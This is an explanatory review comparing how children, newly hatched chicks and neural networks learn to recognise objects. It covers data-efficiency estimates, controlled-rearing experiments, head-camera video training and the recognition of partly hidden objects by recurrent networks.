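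Estimates of how many images a child has seen depend heavily on the assumed rate. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) estimated that a five-year-old has made about 254 million fixations, the pauses between eye movements. Counting a new image roughly every second instead gives 85 million, and roughly every eight seconds gives 11 million. An ordinary CNN's ninety passes through ImageNet fall within this range, so we cannot tell from the count alone whether a child has had more or less visual experience than the network.

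The count also weights all images equally, however informative they are. A child who plays with a cup for ten minutes receives 300 images of one cup, whereas ImageNet has over a thousand photographs per category, mostly of different objects. Huber and colleagues cite recordings from head-mounted cameras showing that toddlers see a few objects of each kind very often. This lack of variety could be a handicap, but seeing one cup from many sides may teach a child how any object's appearance changes as it turns.

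Children also choose what to look at, and they turn objects over in their hands. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, 12 minutes of a toddler's gaze were enough for a model to learn to recognise individual objects from new angles. Adults' gaze worked significantly less well. Random photographs from the web lack this continuity and the depth and touch that accompany a child's view.

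### Children and networks on distorted pictures

Huber and colleagues tested whether people's ability to recognise distorted objects comes from long experience, in which case young children should be much worse at it than adults. They showed 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults pictures for 300 milliseconds each, followed by a noise mask. The children then pointed to one of 16 icons to identify the object. Some children saw pictures with up to 35 per cent of the pixels turned black or white. Others saw eidolons, which are pictures with their local detail smeared and displaced.

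Accuracy rose with age, most sharply between the groups aged 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. But as the distortion increased, even the youngest children lost little more accuracy than adults did, relative to their own accuracy on clear pictures. Much of their lower accuracy came from a few categories. They recognised 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, for example, compared with 97 per cent for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on airplanes.

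The networks were all CNNs, with very different amounts of training:

| Network | Different images | Presentations | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million | Below 4- to 6-year-olds |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million | Below 4- to 6-year-olds |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | Similar to 6- to 7-year-olds |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | Similar to BiT-M |
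| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | Similar to 13- to 15-year-olds |

More training data therefore did make the networks more robust, but SWAG needed about nine times as many image presentations as a 13- to 15-year-old has had fixations. The evidence that humans learn from less data is weaker if one counts different images, because BiT-M's 14 million are within the range estimated for children. BiT-M was also about as robust as SWSL with far fewer different images, which Huber and colleagues take to suggest that the total number of presentations matters more than the number of different images.

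The design favoured people because the team used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, and because it could not match the kind of images that children and networks had learned from. According to *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, children's recognition in clutter, noise and unusual lighting does not reach adult level until at least the age of 10. This is compatible with the results of Huber and colleagues, in which absolute accuracy kept rising while the relative loss from distortion stayed nearly constant.

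Training on more data did not make the networks see as children do. Children aged 4 to 6 chose shape over texture 88 per cent of the time, while no network exceeded 57 per cent. The network trained on the most data did not score highest. Children and adults also tended to fail on the same distorted pictures. Their error consistency (κ) averaged 0.36 across age groups, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

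### Outlines shown for a tenth of a second

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) set a harder task for younger children in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, the conference version of the work. They tested 128 children aged 3 to 5. The children saw the outline of an object for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with masks before and after it, and chose between two names. The outlines were complete, distorted or missing some parts. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct.

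Four- and five-year-olds beat chance in every condition, even at 100 milliseconds. Three-year-olds beat chance at every speed with complete outlines, but only at some slower speeds with the other pictures. The final study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2025 and concluded that children as young as three succeeded at 100 milliseconds even with sparse and disrupted pictures.

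Ayzenberg and Lourenco trained a classifier on each network's features using ordinary photographs, then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with 5 to 300 photographs and kept the best result, but the networks still rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. Recurrent versions of VOneNet, the CNN with a first stage modelled on V1, generally beat feedforward versions, and training on pictures with altered styles helped. One recurrent version trained on 1.5 million images did as well as or better than a ConvNeXt trained on 14 million, about nine times as many.

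In the final study, models matched children only if they had been trained on more examples of objects than a child could experience. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the only models to perform better than children had more visual experience than any human could have.

Networks may need so much data partly because of the kind of images they are trained on. Most three-year-olds have seen drawings in picture books, while collections such as ImageNet consist mainly of photographs. A web collection of billions of images includes many drawings, so it may help because of those drawings as well as its size.

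### The argument from evolution

A child starts with a visual system that evolution has shaped over millions of years, not with random weights. Comparing a child's first five years with a network's entire training therefore leaves out much of what enables the child to learn. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2021), in *A Four-Year-Old Can Outperform ResNet-50*, attributed children's robustness after little experience to processing "optimised during evolution". Their 2023 paper adds other possible explanations, such as the better quality of the images children see, and dreams and imagination that recombine memories into extra training examples.

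Studies of infants suggest that object perception develops early. Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* describes how researchers scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds looking at pictures from 12 categories, and could predict the category from activity along the visual pathway. *Perception of an object's global shape* reports that infants classified objects by shape better than several networks did, and suggests that robust shape perception may not need extensive experience.

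These results do not show that the categories are inborn. Infants in their first year are awake for about 11.5 hours a day, so at one image every two seconds, a two-month-old has seen about 1.2 million images, roughly as many as in one pass through ImageNet. These images are blurred and repetitive, but enough for some learning.

The size of the genome also limits the head start that evolution can provide. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the cortex has many trillions of connections. Genes can therefore specify the general pattern of wiring, rules of growth and what a baby prefers to look at, but they cannot set each connection separately, the way training sets each weight in a network.

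Prior learning also matters for adults and networks. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) tested how people and networks learned new objects under matched conditions, including the images and the feedback. The networks learned from about as few examples as the people did. But they first learned features specific to the training images and only later generalised to new ones, whereas people generalised almost at once.

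To separate the effects of evolution from those of early experience, researchers would need learners whose whole visual history is known. They cannot control what a child sees from birth, but they can control what a newly hatched chick sees.

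## Do animals learn from less when the visual experience is matched?

Newly hatched chicks have no clear advantage over networks with similar visual experience in recognising a single object from new angles, but they do better than the networks at other tasks, such as recognising that object against a new background. These findings come from combining controlled rearing, in which experimenters decide everything an animal sees from birth, with matched-experience training, in which they train a network on images the animal could have seen.

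Chicks suit controlled rearing because they can walk and feed themselves on their first day. Newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, and watching the parent could teach them how objects change in appearance. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see in their first days and trying to stay near it, so an experimenter can test recognition by watching where a chick goes. Results from chicks are only indirect evidence about primates, because the bird brain arranges its visual circuits in clusters instead of layers, although the cell types and connections resemble those of mammals.

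### One object for a week

Justin Wood ran the best-known experiment in 2013. He hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, one screen at a time showed a virtual object about 8 centimetres long, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Nothing else in the chamber looked like an object, including the food, which was loose grain.

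In the second week, the chick had a 20-minute test every hour, with its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time beside its own object. Wood used 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, and showed each range 14 times. The chicks recognised their object across the new ranges, even when the new views of it differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had grown up with than the unfamiliar object did. They therefore could not have been matching raw images.

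In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) reduced the experience further. Ten chicks saw only three still images of an object, 15 degrees apart, which changed once a second. The chicks then preferred their object on 59 per cent of trials with new viewpoints, where chance is 50 per cent. Similarity between the images, measured in pixels or with a simple model of V1, did not explain the result. However, the chicks' visual input was more varied than three images, because a chick that walks around a chamber sees each picture at many sizes and angles.

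These percentages measure attachment as well as recognition, because a chick that recognises its object may still go to look at the other one. The chicks' scores are therefore not on the same scale as a network's accuracy, and a network that scores higher than a chick does not necessarily recognise objects better.

### A network in the same chamber

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues rebuilt Wood's chambers in a video game engine. A virtual animal walked to random places while looking at the object, and stopped to turn and tilt its head. A camera on its head recorded images 64 pixels wide. They collected 10,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions in Wood's experiment and used them to train ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, from random weights.

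The team trained networks with five self-supervised methods. To test each network, they froze its weights and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two objects apart, training it on 11 of the viewpoint ranges and testing it on the twelfth. They repeated this for every range. Average accuracy ranged from 68.5 per cent for a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it, to 82.6 per cent for SimCLR, a contrastive method. All five methods beat chance in all four conditions.

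Learning accounts for only part of these scores. The team also tested CNNs of different depths with random weights:

| Network | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-layer CNN, SimCLR | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| 34-layer CNN, SimCLR | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| 4-layer CNN, trained on neighbouring video frames | 52.5 | 77.2 |

The untrained 34-layer CNN did better than the ResNet-18 trained with a variational autoencoder. Convolution and pooling already give some tolerance to changes of view, which the classifier can use. The small networks are better evidence for learning, because they started near chance and came to recognise the object.

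Whether the networks saw more or less than the chicks depends on how one counts. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a brain learns from about ten images a second. If a chick sleeps half the time, its first week contains

10 × 3,600 × 12 × 7 = 3.02 million images.

Each network had 10,000 different images, about 17 minutes' worth, but went through them 100 times, for a million presentations. At one new image every two seconds, the rate assumed earlier for a child, a chick would see only about 151,000 images in its week. The networks had fewer different images than the chicks on either estimate, but whether they had more presentations depends on which estimate is used. SimCLR's accuracy stopped rising at about 20,000 images.

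The classifier is the weakest point of the comparison because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects seen from 11 sides, whereas a chick had seen one object from one side, without labels. In one of two attempts to address this, the team trained the classifier on a single viewpoint range and tested it on the other 11. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance.

They then removed the labels altogether from the networks that learned from video. A small added network learned to rebuild pictures of the chick's own object from the frozen features, and the test was whether it rebuilt that object with a smaller error than the unfamiliar one. It did for the CNN and for three of four vision transformers. For the CNN, the difference gave a t-value of 9.0 on about 2,400 pictures of each object, which corresponds to

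9.0 × √(2 / 2,400) ≈ 0.26 standard deviations.

If the errors follow a bell-shaped curve, the unfamiliar object would have the larger error in only about 57 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of pictures. The network holds the information without labels, but each picture gives only a weak signal. A chick with 20 minutes to look could combine many of these signals.

The virtual animal's path is another approximation. It covers what a chick could have seen rather than what any real chick saw, and the virtual animal never saw its own wings or feet. The networks also received their images passively, while a chick chooses where to go. When the team trained the same networks on video from cameras worn by adults in everyday surroundings, some did better than with the chamber images, some worse and some the same. This supports the claim that one object is enough to learn the task, but it also suggests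 that the task is too easy to distinguish good visual experience from poor.

### Time as a teaching signal

SimCLR learns from artificial alterations, such as blurring a picture or changing its colours, which no chick experiences. A chick instead sees its object from slightly different angles from one moment to the next. Pandey and colleagues therefore trained networks with the same contrastive loss but a different definition of a matching pair. The networks were trained to produce similar outputs for frames within a window of three, or about 300 milliseconds, and different outputs for frames further apart. Their only cue that two views show the same object is that the views occur close together in time.

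Networks trained in this way learned to recognise the object from new sides, and their pattern of results resembled the chicks'. Chicks find some of the 12 viewpoint ranges harder than others, and this pattern is reliable: the average scores of random halves of the group correlated at 0.84. Nearly all the networks that used time as a learning signal matched the group's pattern at least as well as a typical individual chick did. Because the comparison covers only 12 viewpoint ranges, it gives moderate support to the idea that chicks and networks rely on similar features.

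Animals evidently learn from the order of what they see. Chicks that grow up with an object that turns too fast form a distorted memory of it, and chicks that see an object change jerkily recognise it less well. V1 developed fewer complex cells in rats that saw natural films with the frames in scrambled order.

Networks can learn in this way without a CNN's built-in structure. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers on simulated chick views and concluded that the transformers needed no more data than the chicks. In the 2024 comparison, the CNNs scored somewhat higher than the transformers, as expected with so few images.

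In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), the same group then tested whether a transformer could learn to group new objects by shape. The test objects combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained transformers represented objects of the same colour as similar. After training on 80,000 simulated views of one rotating object, they represented objects of the same shape as similar. They did not develop this grouping when the team restricted where the virtual animal could look or move, so the variety of views mattered more than the number of objects. Part of the shift may have come from the training procedure, which made colour a poor cue by altering the colours of many images and turning others grey. The team argues that the eye does something similar, and that a model of the human retina, with its uneven spread of colour-sensitive cells, could replace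 these artificial alterations.

In 2013, Wood argued that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects from any side. These results changed his view, and with Pandey and colleagues he now argues that a general ability to learn from how views follow one another in time is enough. The simulations show that innate object knowledge is unnecessary for this task, though they cannot rule out that chicks have it.

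### Line drawings and new backgrounds

A good model should also fail where the animal fails. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024), 12 chicks grew up with a moving line drawing of an object, and 11 grew up with the same object shown with colour, texture and shading. All 11 in the second group recognised their object from new viewpoints. After more than 100 hours, the line-drawing group performed at chance overall, although four of the 12 beat chance individually. A second experiment turned the objects through a full circle, which gave the chicks six times as many views. Only one of the ten chicks raised with line drawings beat chance.

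The chicks had also become less attached to the drawings, perhaps because the drawings were less colourful. A third experiment therefore used flat red shapes, shown with surfaces to one group and as outlines to the other. Both groups stayed equally close to their shapes during rearing. Even so, 8 of the 12 chicks reared with surfaces preferred the familiar shape, compared with only 1 of the 10 reared with outlines. Wood and Wood point out that the lack of a preference does not prove that the chicks were unable to tell the drawings apart, since they may have treated both as the same kind of thing.

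Animals with ordinary visual experience are good at recognising objects in drawings. Chimpanzees can do it, and pigeons that have seen a drawn object in one orientation can recognise it when it is rotated in depth. *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction* reports that two macaques recognised sketches with more than 70 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy on individual sketches correlated with AlexNet's predictions at 0.42, as high as the variability of the monkeys' own choices allowed. These findings are compatible with the chicks' failure, because none of the chicks saw realistic objects before drawings. Wood and Wood propose showing chicks the two in that order. They suggest that a newborn brain may need experience of real surfaces, whose borders mark changes in colour and brightness, to develop neurons that respond well to lines.

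*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* found that transformers trained with a time-based objective recognised objects after training on normal objects but not after training on line drawings, just like the chicks. CNNs trained with the same objective succeeded in both cases. Because the CNNs could learn from line drawings and the chicks could not, the CNNs were more sample-efficient here but worse models of the chicks. A likely reason for the CNNs' success with line drawings is that their local filters respond to lines even with random weights.

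The chicks handled new backgrounds better than the models did. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used data from 35 chicks that had spent five days with one object rotating in front of one background picture. The object and background always appeared together, so a learner that relied only on which features occur together would have merged them. The chicks still chose their object well above chance on new backgrounds and from new angles.

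The team put neural networks, including a simple three-layer CNN, in control of virtual chicks in a copy of the chamber. Over a million steps, these agents received a reward in proportion to how much of their view the object filled, and they learned to approach it. But when both test objects appeared on new backgrounds, or both on the old one, the agents with the simple CNN chose at random, and none of the other designs solved the task either. An agent could collect its full reward by walking towards the patterned screen, without separating the object from its background. The chicks faced the same ambiguity but did separate the object from the background.

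This experiment is in one way fairer than the linear classifier test, because the agents had to act on what they had learned without labels. But it tested only particular small networks with a particular reward, and a different learning objective might do better.

Chicks may also have a head start, because waves of spontaneous activity cross an animal's retina before it first sees light and can shape connections in its visual system. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), transformers trained only on simulated retinal waves developed early layers sensitive to edges and later layers sensitive to shapes, with receptive fields that grew from layer to layer. A network that starts with random weights is therefore a poor match for a hatchling. Some abilities also seem to persist despite contrary experience. *Object permanence in newborn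 chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) reports that chicks raised in a virtual world where no object ever hid another still passed tests of tracking a hidden object.

### Learning from a child's head camera

Researchers cannot raise children in controlled chambers, so they record what children see with small head-mounted cameras. One early collection, SAYCam, contains about 400 hours of video from three children. In a 2024 study, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained self-supervised networks on about 200 hours from one of these children, recorded over two years. Across a range of recognition tests, the best networks averaged about 70 per cent of the score of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The results were similar for the other two children.

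A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 8,000 waking hours in two years, so the network had about 2.5 per cent of this child's experience. The result shows that useful vision can come from a small sample of ordinary life, although a network trained on selected photographs learned more. Head-camera video is blurred and shaky, objects often hide one another, and the same few rooms appear repeatedly.

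BabyView is a larger collection, with about 860 hours of video from more than 30 young children. Two 2026 studies used it and reached opposite conclusions about how well networks learn from it, because they tested different abilities.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained transformers to predict how a scene changes. The network receives one video frame and 10 per cent of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches mainly need to show what has moved. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the real frame.

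The team then obtained answers from the network without further training. To find the outline of a cup, for example, the software copies one patch of the cup to a slightly different position in the second frame and has the network predict the whole picture. If the network has learned that the parts of an object move together, the entire cup moves in its prediction while the table stays still, and the pixels that moved are those of the cup. Similar manipulations give the motion of each point and, with pictures from two cameras side by side, its relative distance.

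After training on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life, the network tracked motion in real videos about as well as leading networks trained for that purpose with labels. It judged which of two points was further away with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and found the outlines of objects about as well as some networks trained on labelled outlines. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did nearly as well on most tasks, as did a version that went through that child's recordings only once, in roughly chronological order. Training on about 7,000 hours of more varied video brought only modest gains.

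Some of the tests favoured the network. It used two views to judge depth, while most of the networks it was compared with had only one. In the test of physical understanding, a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real next frame than the unchanged first frame was, which is an easy standard to meet. The team also had no matching data from children, so they compared the network with other networks instead. The most informative result is that training on children's video instead of the usual data reduced the network's ability to predict responses in higher visual areas by only about 2 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for V-JEPA 2, a leading video network.

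What this network learned is where things are and how they move. Aw and colleagues note that it does not address how children learn what things are called. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, studied that question with the same recordings, using 863 hours of video and the 673 hours of speech that went with it. They trained one network to match frames with the words spoken at the time, and another to produce the words from the frames. In each test trial, a network had to choose between two options, so chance was 50 per cent:

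| Training data | Matching network (%) | Caption-writing network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView, from children | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Photographs with captions | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| The same photographs, all captions shuffled | 48.8 | 49.4 |

The four sets were of similar size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The team measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better real pairs of picture and words matched than random pairs. The captioned photographs scored 0.916 and BabyView 0.012. Parents seldom describe what is in front of a child at that moment, and often talk about what has just happened or is about to happen. Unlike these networks, a child can follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger.

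The result looks worse than earlier work, but the tests differed. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a matching network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, and it picked the right picture out of four in about 62 per cent of trials, against 25 per cent by chance. Those pictures came from the same child's video and covered 22 common categories. The EgoBabyVLM test used new pictures and covered grammar as well as nouns and adjectives. A network can evidently learn to match a particular child's words with familiar scenes well before it learns what those words mean elsewhere.

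Cai and colleagues made gains with a gradual sequence of image quality, which suggests that better use of the same video may close part of the gap. Their networks also came to respond to an apparent drop in the floor somewhat as infants do. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) points to infants' repeated views of the same individual objects as a possible answer.

### Learning a new category once vision is mature

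A child who learns "giraffe" from one picture already knows how to see. Comparing that child with a network that starts from random weights confuses learning to see with learning a new category. Omniglot, an early laboratory test of few-example learning, illustrates the problem. Lake and colleagues collected 20 hand-drawn copies of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and published the main results in 2015. Given one example of a new character, people and networks had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent for a standard CNN and 8 per cent for a CNN trained specifically to compare pairs of images.

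The best system, a program that represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes, had an error of 3.3 per cent. It had already learned from 30 other alphabets how people usually draw, so it was not learning from a single example alone. Most people who took the test had also been reading and writing for years. Part of the gap between people and CNNs reflected what each had learned beforehand.

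Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky analysed this kind of learning mathematically in 2022. They assumed that the visual system stays fixed and that a learner simply averages the activity patterns x of the m examples it has seen:

p = (1/m) · Σ x.

The learner does this for each of two new categories and assigns a new image to the category with the nearer average. If the two categories are equally spread out, and their examples do not vary along the line that joins their centres, the accuracy depends on a signal-to-noise ratio of about

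SNR ≈ ½ · d² · √(D · m).

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two categories, measured in units of the spread within a category, and D is the number of independent directions in which examples vary. The share of correct answers is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of the SNR. With d² = 0.3 and D = 36, one example gives an SNR of 0.9 and 82 per cent correct, and four examples give an SNR of 1.8 and 96 per cent correct. A larger D improves accuracy because the accidental features of one example are then unlikely to line up with those of another.

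The team applied this rule to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 categories that the network had never learned. With five examples of each category, the network could tell pairs of new categories apart with 98.6 per cent accuracy, and with one example, about 92 per cent. The rule also worked well above chance on recordings from macaque IT, and better there than on recordings from V4. These results show that IT represents new objects in a form that makes a few examples enough to tell them apart, although they come from calculations on recorded activity and did not test the monkeys' own learning.

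Michael Lee and DiCarlo tested the idea against human behaviour in 2023. They measured how quickly people learned to identify new three-dimensional objects, over about 371,000 trials, and compared the learning curves with those of 2,408 models. Each model combined a fixed layer of a pre-trained network with a simple learning rule that adjusted one set of output weights. Models that used high layers matched human learning surprisingly well. But none reproduced all the repeatable human behaviour, so human learning must also involve something these simple rules lack.

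### Which gap is left

The matched experiments show that networks do not need millions of labelled photographs to recognise an object from a new side. They also weaken the claim that only people can learn a category from a handful of examples, since a network with prior visual training can do it too. The remaining gap is in how much general vision a learner gets from ordinary, unlabelled experience. Chicks can separate an object from its background after five days of seeing both, and toddlers learn what words refer to even though the speech they hear rarely matches what they see. Networks given similar input have so far done neither well.

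The size of this gap is unknown, partly because no network has had a child's full experience and no child starts from random weights. Aw and colleagues' results suggest that part of the gap comes from the learning objective, since a network that predicted motion lost much less performance than V-JEPA 2 did when trained on children's video. If so, a better objective may reduce the need for data more than a larger network would. Children's robustness to distorted pictures is a demanding target for networks trained on a child's own video.

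## How do networks and animals recognise partly hidden objects?

Newly hatched chicks recognise a familiar shape when something covers part of it, and people can often name an object with nine-tenths of it missing. CNNs trained only on whole objects do much worse. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups took this gap as evidence that vision needs recurrent connections to handle occlusion. A larger comparison in 2026 found that feedforward networks can do nearly as well if they are deep enough and are trained on occluded images.

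### Chicks, pigeons and infants

Someone who sees a cat behind a fence perceives one cat rather than a row of strips. Psychologists call this amodal completion. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, tested for it with imprinting. They raised 152 chicks, each alone with a red cardboard triangle. On the third day, they put each chick in a cage for six minutes with a different object at either end and measured how long it stayed near each one.

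In the main test, one object was a triangle with a black bar across its middle. The other was a triangle with the middle strip cut out and the same bar placed where it covered nothing. Both showed the same amounts of red and black, but the chicks preferred the occluded triangle. They might have liked compact objects, so the team also cut the second bar in half and set the halves against the gap, which gave the broken triangle a continuous outline. The chicks still preferred the occluded one.

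A second experiment reversed the order. Chicks raised with an occluded triangle later preferred a complete triangle to a broken one, while chicks raised with the broken triangle preferred the broken one. A general preference for complete shapes or for more red cannot explain both results.

The chicks had little chance to learn to recognise partly hidden objects. They lived in darkness until they reached the laboratory, and then spent about 48 hours in a plain grey cage where, in the first experiment, nothing could have covered the triangle. The experiments do not show how much of the triangle a chick must see to recognise it.

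Evidence from pigeons is mixed. In a 1954 study, pigeons that had learned to tell a triangle from a square still did so when a bar covered part of each. In a 1980 study, pigeons trained to respond to a triangle responded more to one with a piece cut off than to one with a piece covered. Regolin and Vallortigara suspect that animals trained with food attend to whichever local feature earns the reward, whereas imprinted animals attend to the whole object.

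Completion may also depend on which half of the brain receives the image. In *Hemispheric differences in the recognition of partly occluded objects*, Vallortigara (2004) tested chicks with one eye patched. The findings suggest that the circuits fed by the left eye, mostly in the right hemisphere, analyse a scene more as a whole, while those fed by the right eye analyse it more by its features.

Human infants also perceive partly hidden objects as whole, but at first only with the help of motion. In *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy* (1983), four-month-olds saw an object whose middle was hidden behind a nearer one. They perceived a single connected object when its visible ends moved together, but not when the ends stayed still. The chicks succeeded with stationary displays, perhaps because they have much more mature vision at hatching than babies have at birth.

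### Why occluded objects take the brain longer

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles with only randomly chosen parts visible. With about 35 per cent of the object visible, people chose the right category 80 per cent of the time. With about 10 per cent visible, they were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They also did well with unfamiliar shapes. The missing parts of these pictures were deleted, as in the broken outlines that preschool children can name, and people did better when a black surface visibly covered them instead.

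The brain takes longer over such pictures. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, cite a series of studies in which neural responses that distinguish objects appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds later when the objects were occluded. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured the delay with MEG in 15 people, who saw each picture for 34 milliseconds. At every moment, a classifier tried to tell from the recordings which of two objects the person was seeing:

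| | Whole object | 60% occluded |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier first beats chance | 79 ms | 123 ms |
| Classifier is most accurate | 139 ms | 199 ms |

A noise mask followed the picture on half of the trials. The mask had no significant effect when the object was whole. When 60 per cent of the object was occluded, the mask lowered people's accuracy and removed the late peak in the MEG signal. Tang and colleagues likewise found that masking hurt recognition of partial objects far more than recognition of whole ones. They also compared individual pictures using earlier recordings from electrodes in epilepsy patients' brains. Pictures that produced later responses in the patients were more vulnerable to masking in other volunteers, although the correlation was only 0.37.

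Both the delay and the masking effect fit recurrent processing. Signals take about 10 milliseconds per visual area, so a 50-millisecond delay leaves time for them to travel sideways or backwards several times. Masking should particularly disrupt these recurrent signals, because they return to early areas that are already responding to the mask, whereas the first wave of activity from the picture stays ahead of the mask's.

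Neither finding proves that recurrence is involved. An occluded object offers less to respond to, so its signal could be weaker and take longer to detect. Rajaei and colleagues checked this by training their classifier on whole objects and testing it on occluded ones, and then doing the reverse. A difference in signal strength should have made one direction work much better than the other. Both worked about equally well, with the best match shifted in time, which suggests a real delay.

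However, a longer feedforward route would also take more time, and a mask could interrupt it too. Timing is also an imperfect way to tell feedforward from recurrent processing. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that feedback can act on the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds, so even early responses may include some feedback. After the first wave, feedforward and recurrent activity overlap in space and time, according to *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. Kang and colleagues conclude that the delay and masking show processing spread out over time, which need not be recurrent.

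Experiments that intervene in the brain give stronger evidence. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* studied illusory contours, the edges that people see where a picture only hints at them. Some neurons in the upper layers of mouse V1 respond to such edges, although the layer that receives input from the eyes does not represent them. When the researchers used light to activate those neurons, the surrounding neurons completed the activity pattern with nothing on the screen. This shows that circuits within V1 can fill in a missing edge, but the experiment did not test recognition of hidden objects.

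In monkeys, the likely source of feedback is the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Kang and colleagues describe recordings in which V4 neurons' responses to occluded shapes peaked twice, and many prefrontal neurons peaked between the two. According to Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, researchers used a drug to temporarily silence parts of this region while macaques told objects apart, and concluded that it is critical for rapid recognition. That study concerned difficult images in general, and occluded objects are one kind.

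### The case for recurrent networks

An early recurrent model, described in *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2013), filled in missing parts of objects, but it beat its strongest feedforward rival only when much of the object was hidden. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a more systematic comparison. They trained small CNNs to name a computer-generated digit beneath scattered fragments of other digits. In a recurrent CNN, the input z to a unit at time step t has up to three parts:

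z(t) = w_B · h_below(t) + w_L · h_same(t−1) + w_T · h_above(t−1) + b.

Here h stands for the outputs of the layer below, the same layer and the layer above, and each w is a learned filter. The letters B, L and T mark bottom-up, lateral (sideways) and top-down connections. Without the second and third terms, this is an ordinary convolution. All the networks had two convolutional layers, and the recurrent ones ran for four time steps. Recurrent connections add weights, so the team also tested two enlarged feedforward networks. The last two columns give the share of digits each network got wrong:

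| Network | Weights | 10 fragments (%) | 50 fragments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 9,898 | 6.2 | 75.6 |
| Feedforward, more filters | 38,218 | 4.2 | 68.5 |
| Feedforward, larger filters | 26,794 | 1.7 | 29.6 |
| Top-down connections | 19,114 | 1.3 | 17.0 |
| Lateral connections | 28,330 | 0.8 | 11.1 |
| Lateral and top-down | 37,546 | 0.8 | 9.3 |

The feedforward network with larger filters had learned the digits well but had difficulty with the fragments. After training on images with 50 fragments, it misclassified only 0.34 per cent of clean digits, fewer than any recurrent network did.

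Recurrent networks may do better partly because their units have larger receptive fields, as Spoerer and colleagues suggest. In images 32 pixels wide, the calculated receptive field of a second-layer unit is 8 pixels wide in the plain network and 14 in the network with larger filters. Each time step after the first adds 4 pixels in the network with 3×3 lateral connections, so after four steps the width is 8 + 3 × 4 = 20. Among these three networks, error rates were lower where receptive fields were larger. Recurrence also helped with random noise on handwritten digits, so its benefit was not specific to occlusion.

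Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, used more natural images. Their datasets contain pairs of views, one for each eye, of handwritten digits, clothes and 79 household objects, each partly hidden behind other objects. The study also included a feedforward control with four convolutional layers instead of two. The recurrent networks still outperformed feedforward networks with similar numbers of weights. Over successive time steps, their internal response to an occluded object became more like their response to the same object in full view, and they corrected some initial misclassifications.

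Tang and colleagues tested larger networks with a different method. They trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's responses to whole objects, then tested it on partial ones. When less than 40 per cent of an object was visible, the network did significantly worse than people. Several deeper CNNs, including a 50-layer ResNet, also did worse than people. Further training on whole objects did not help.

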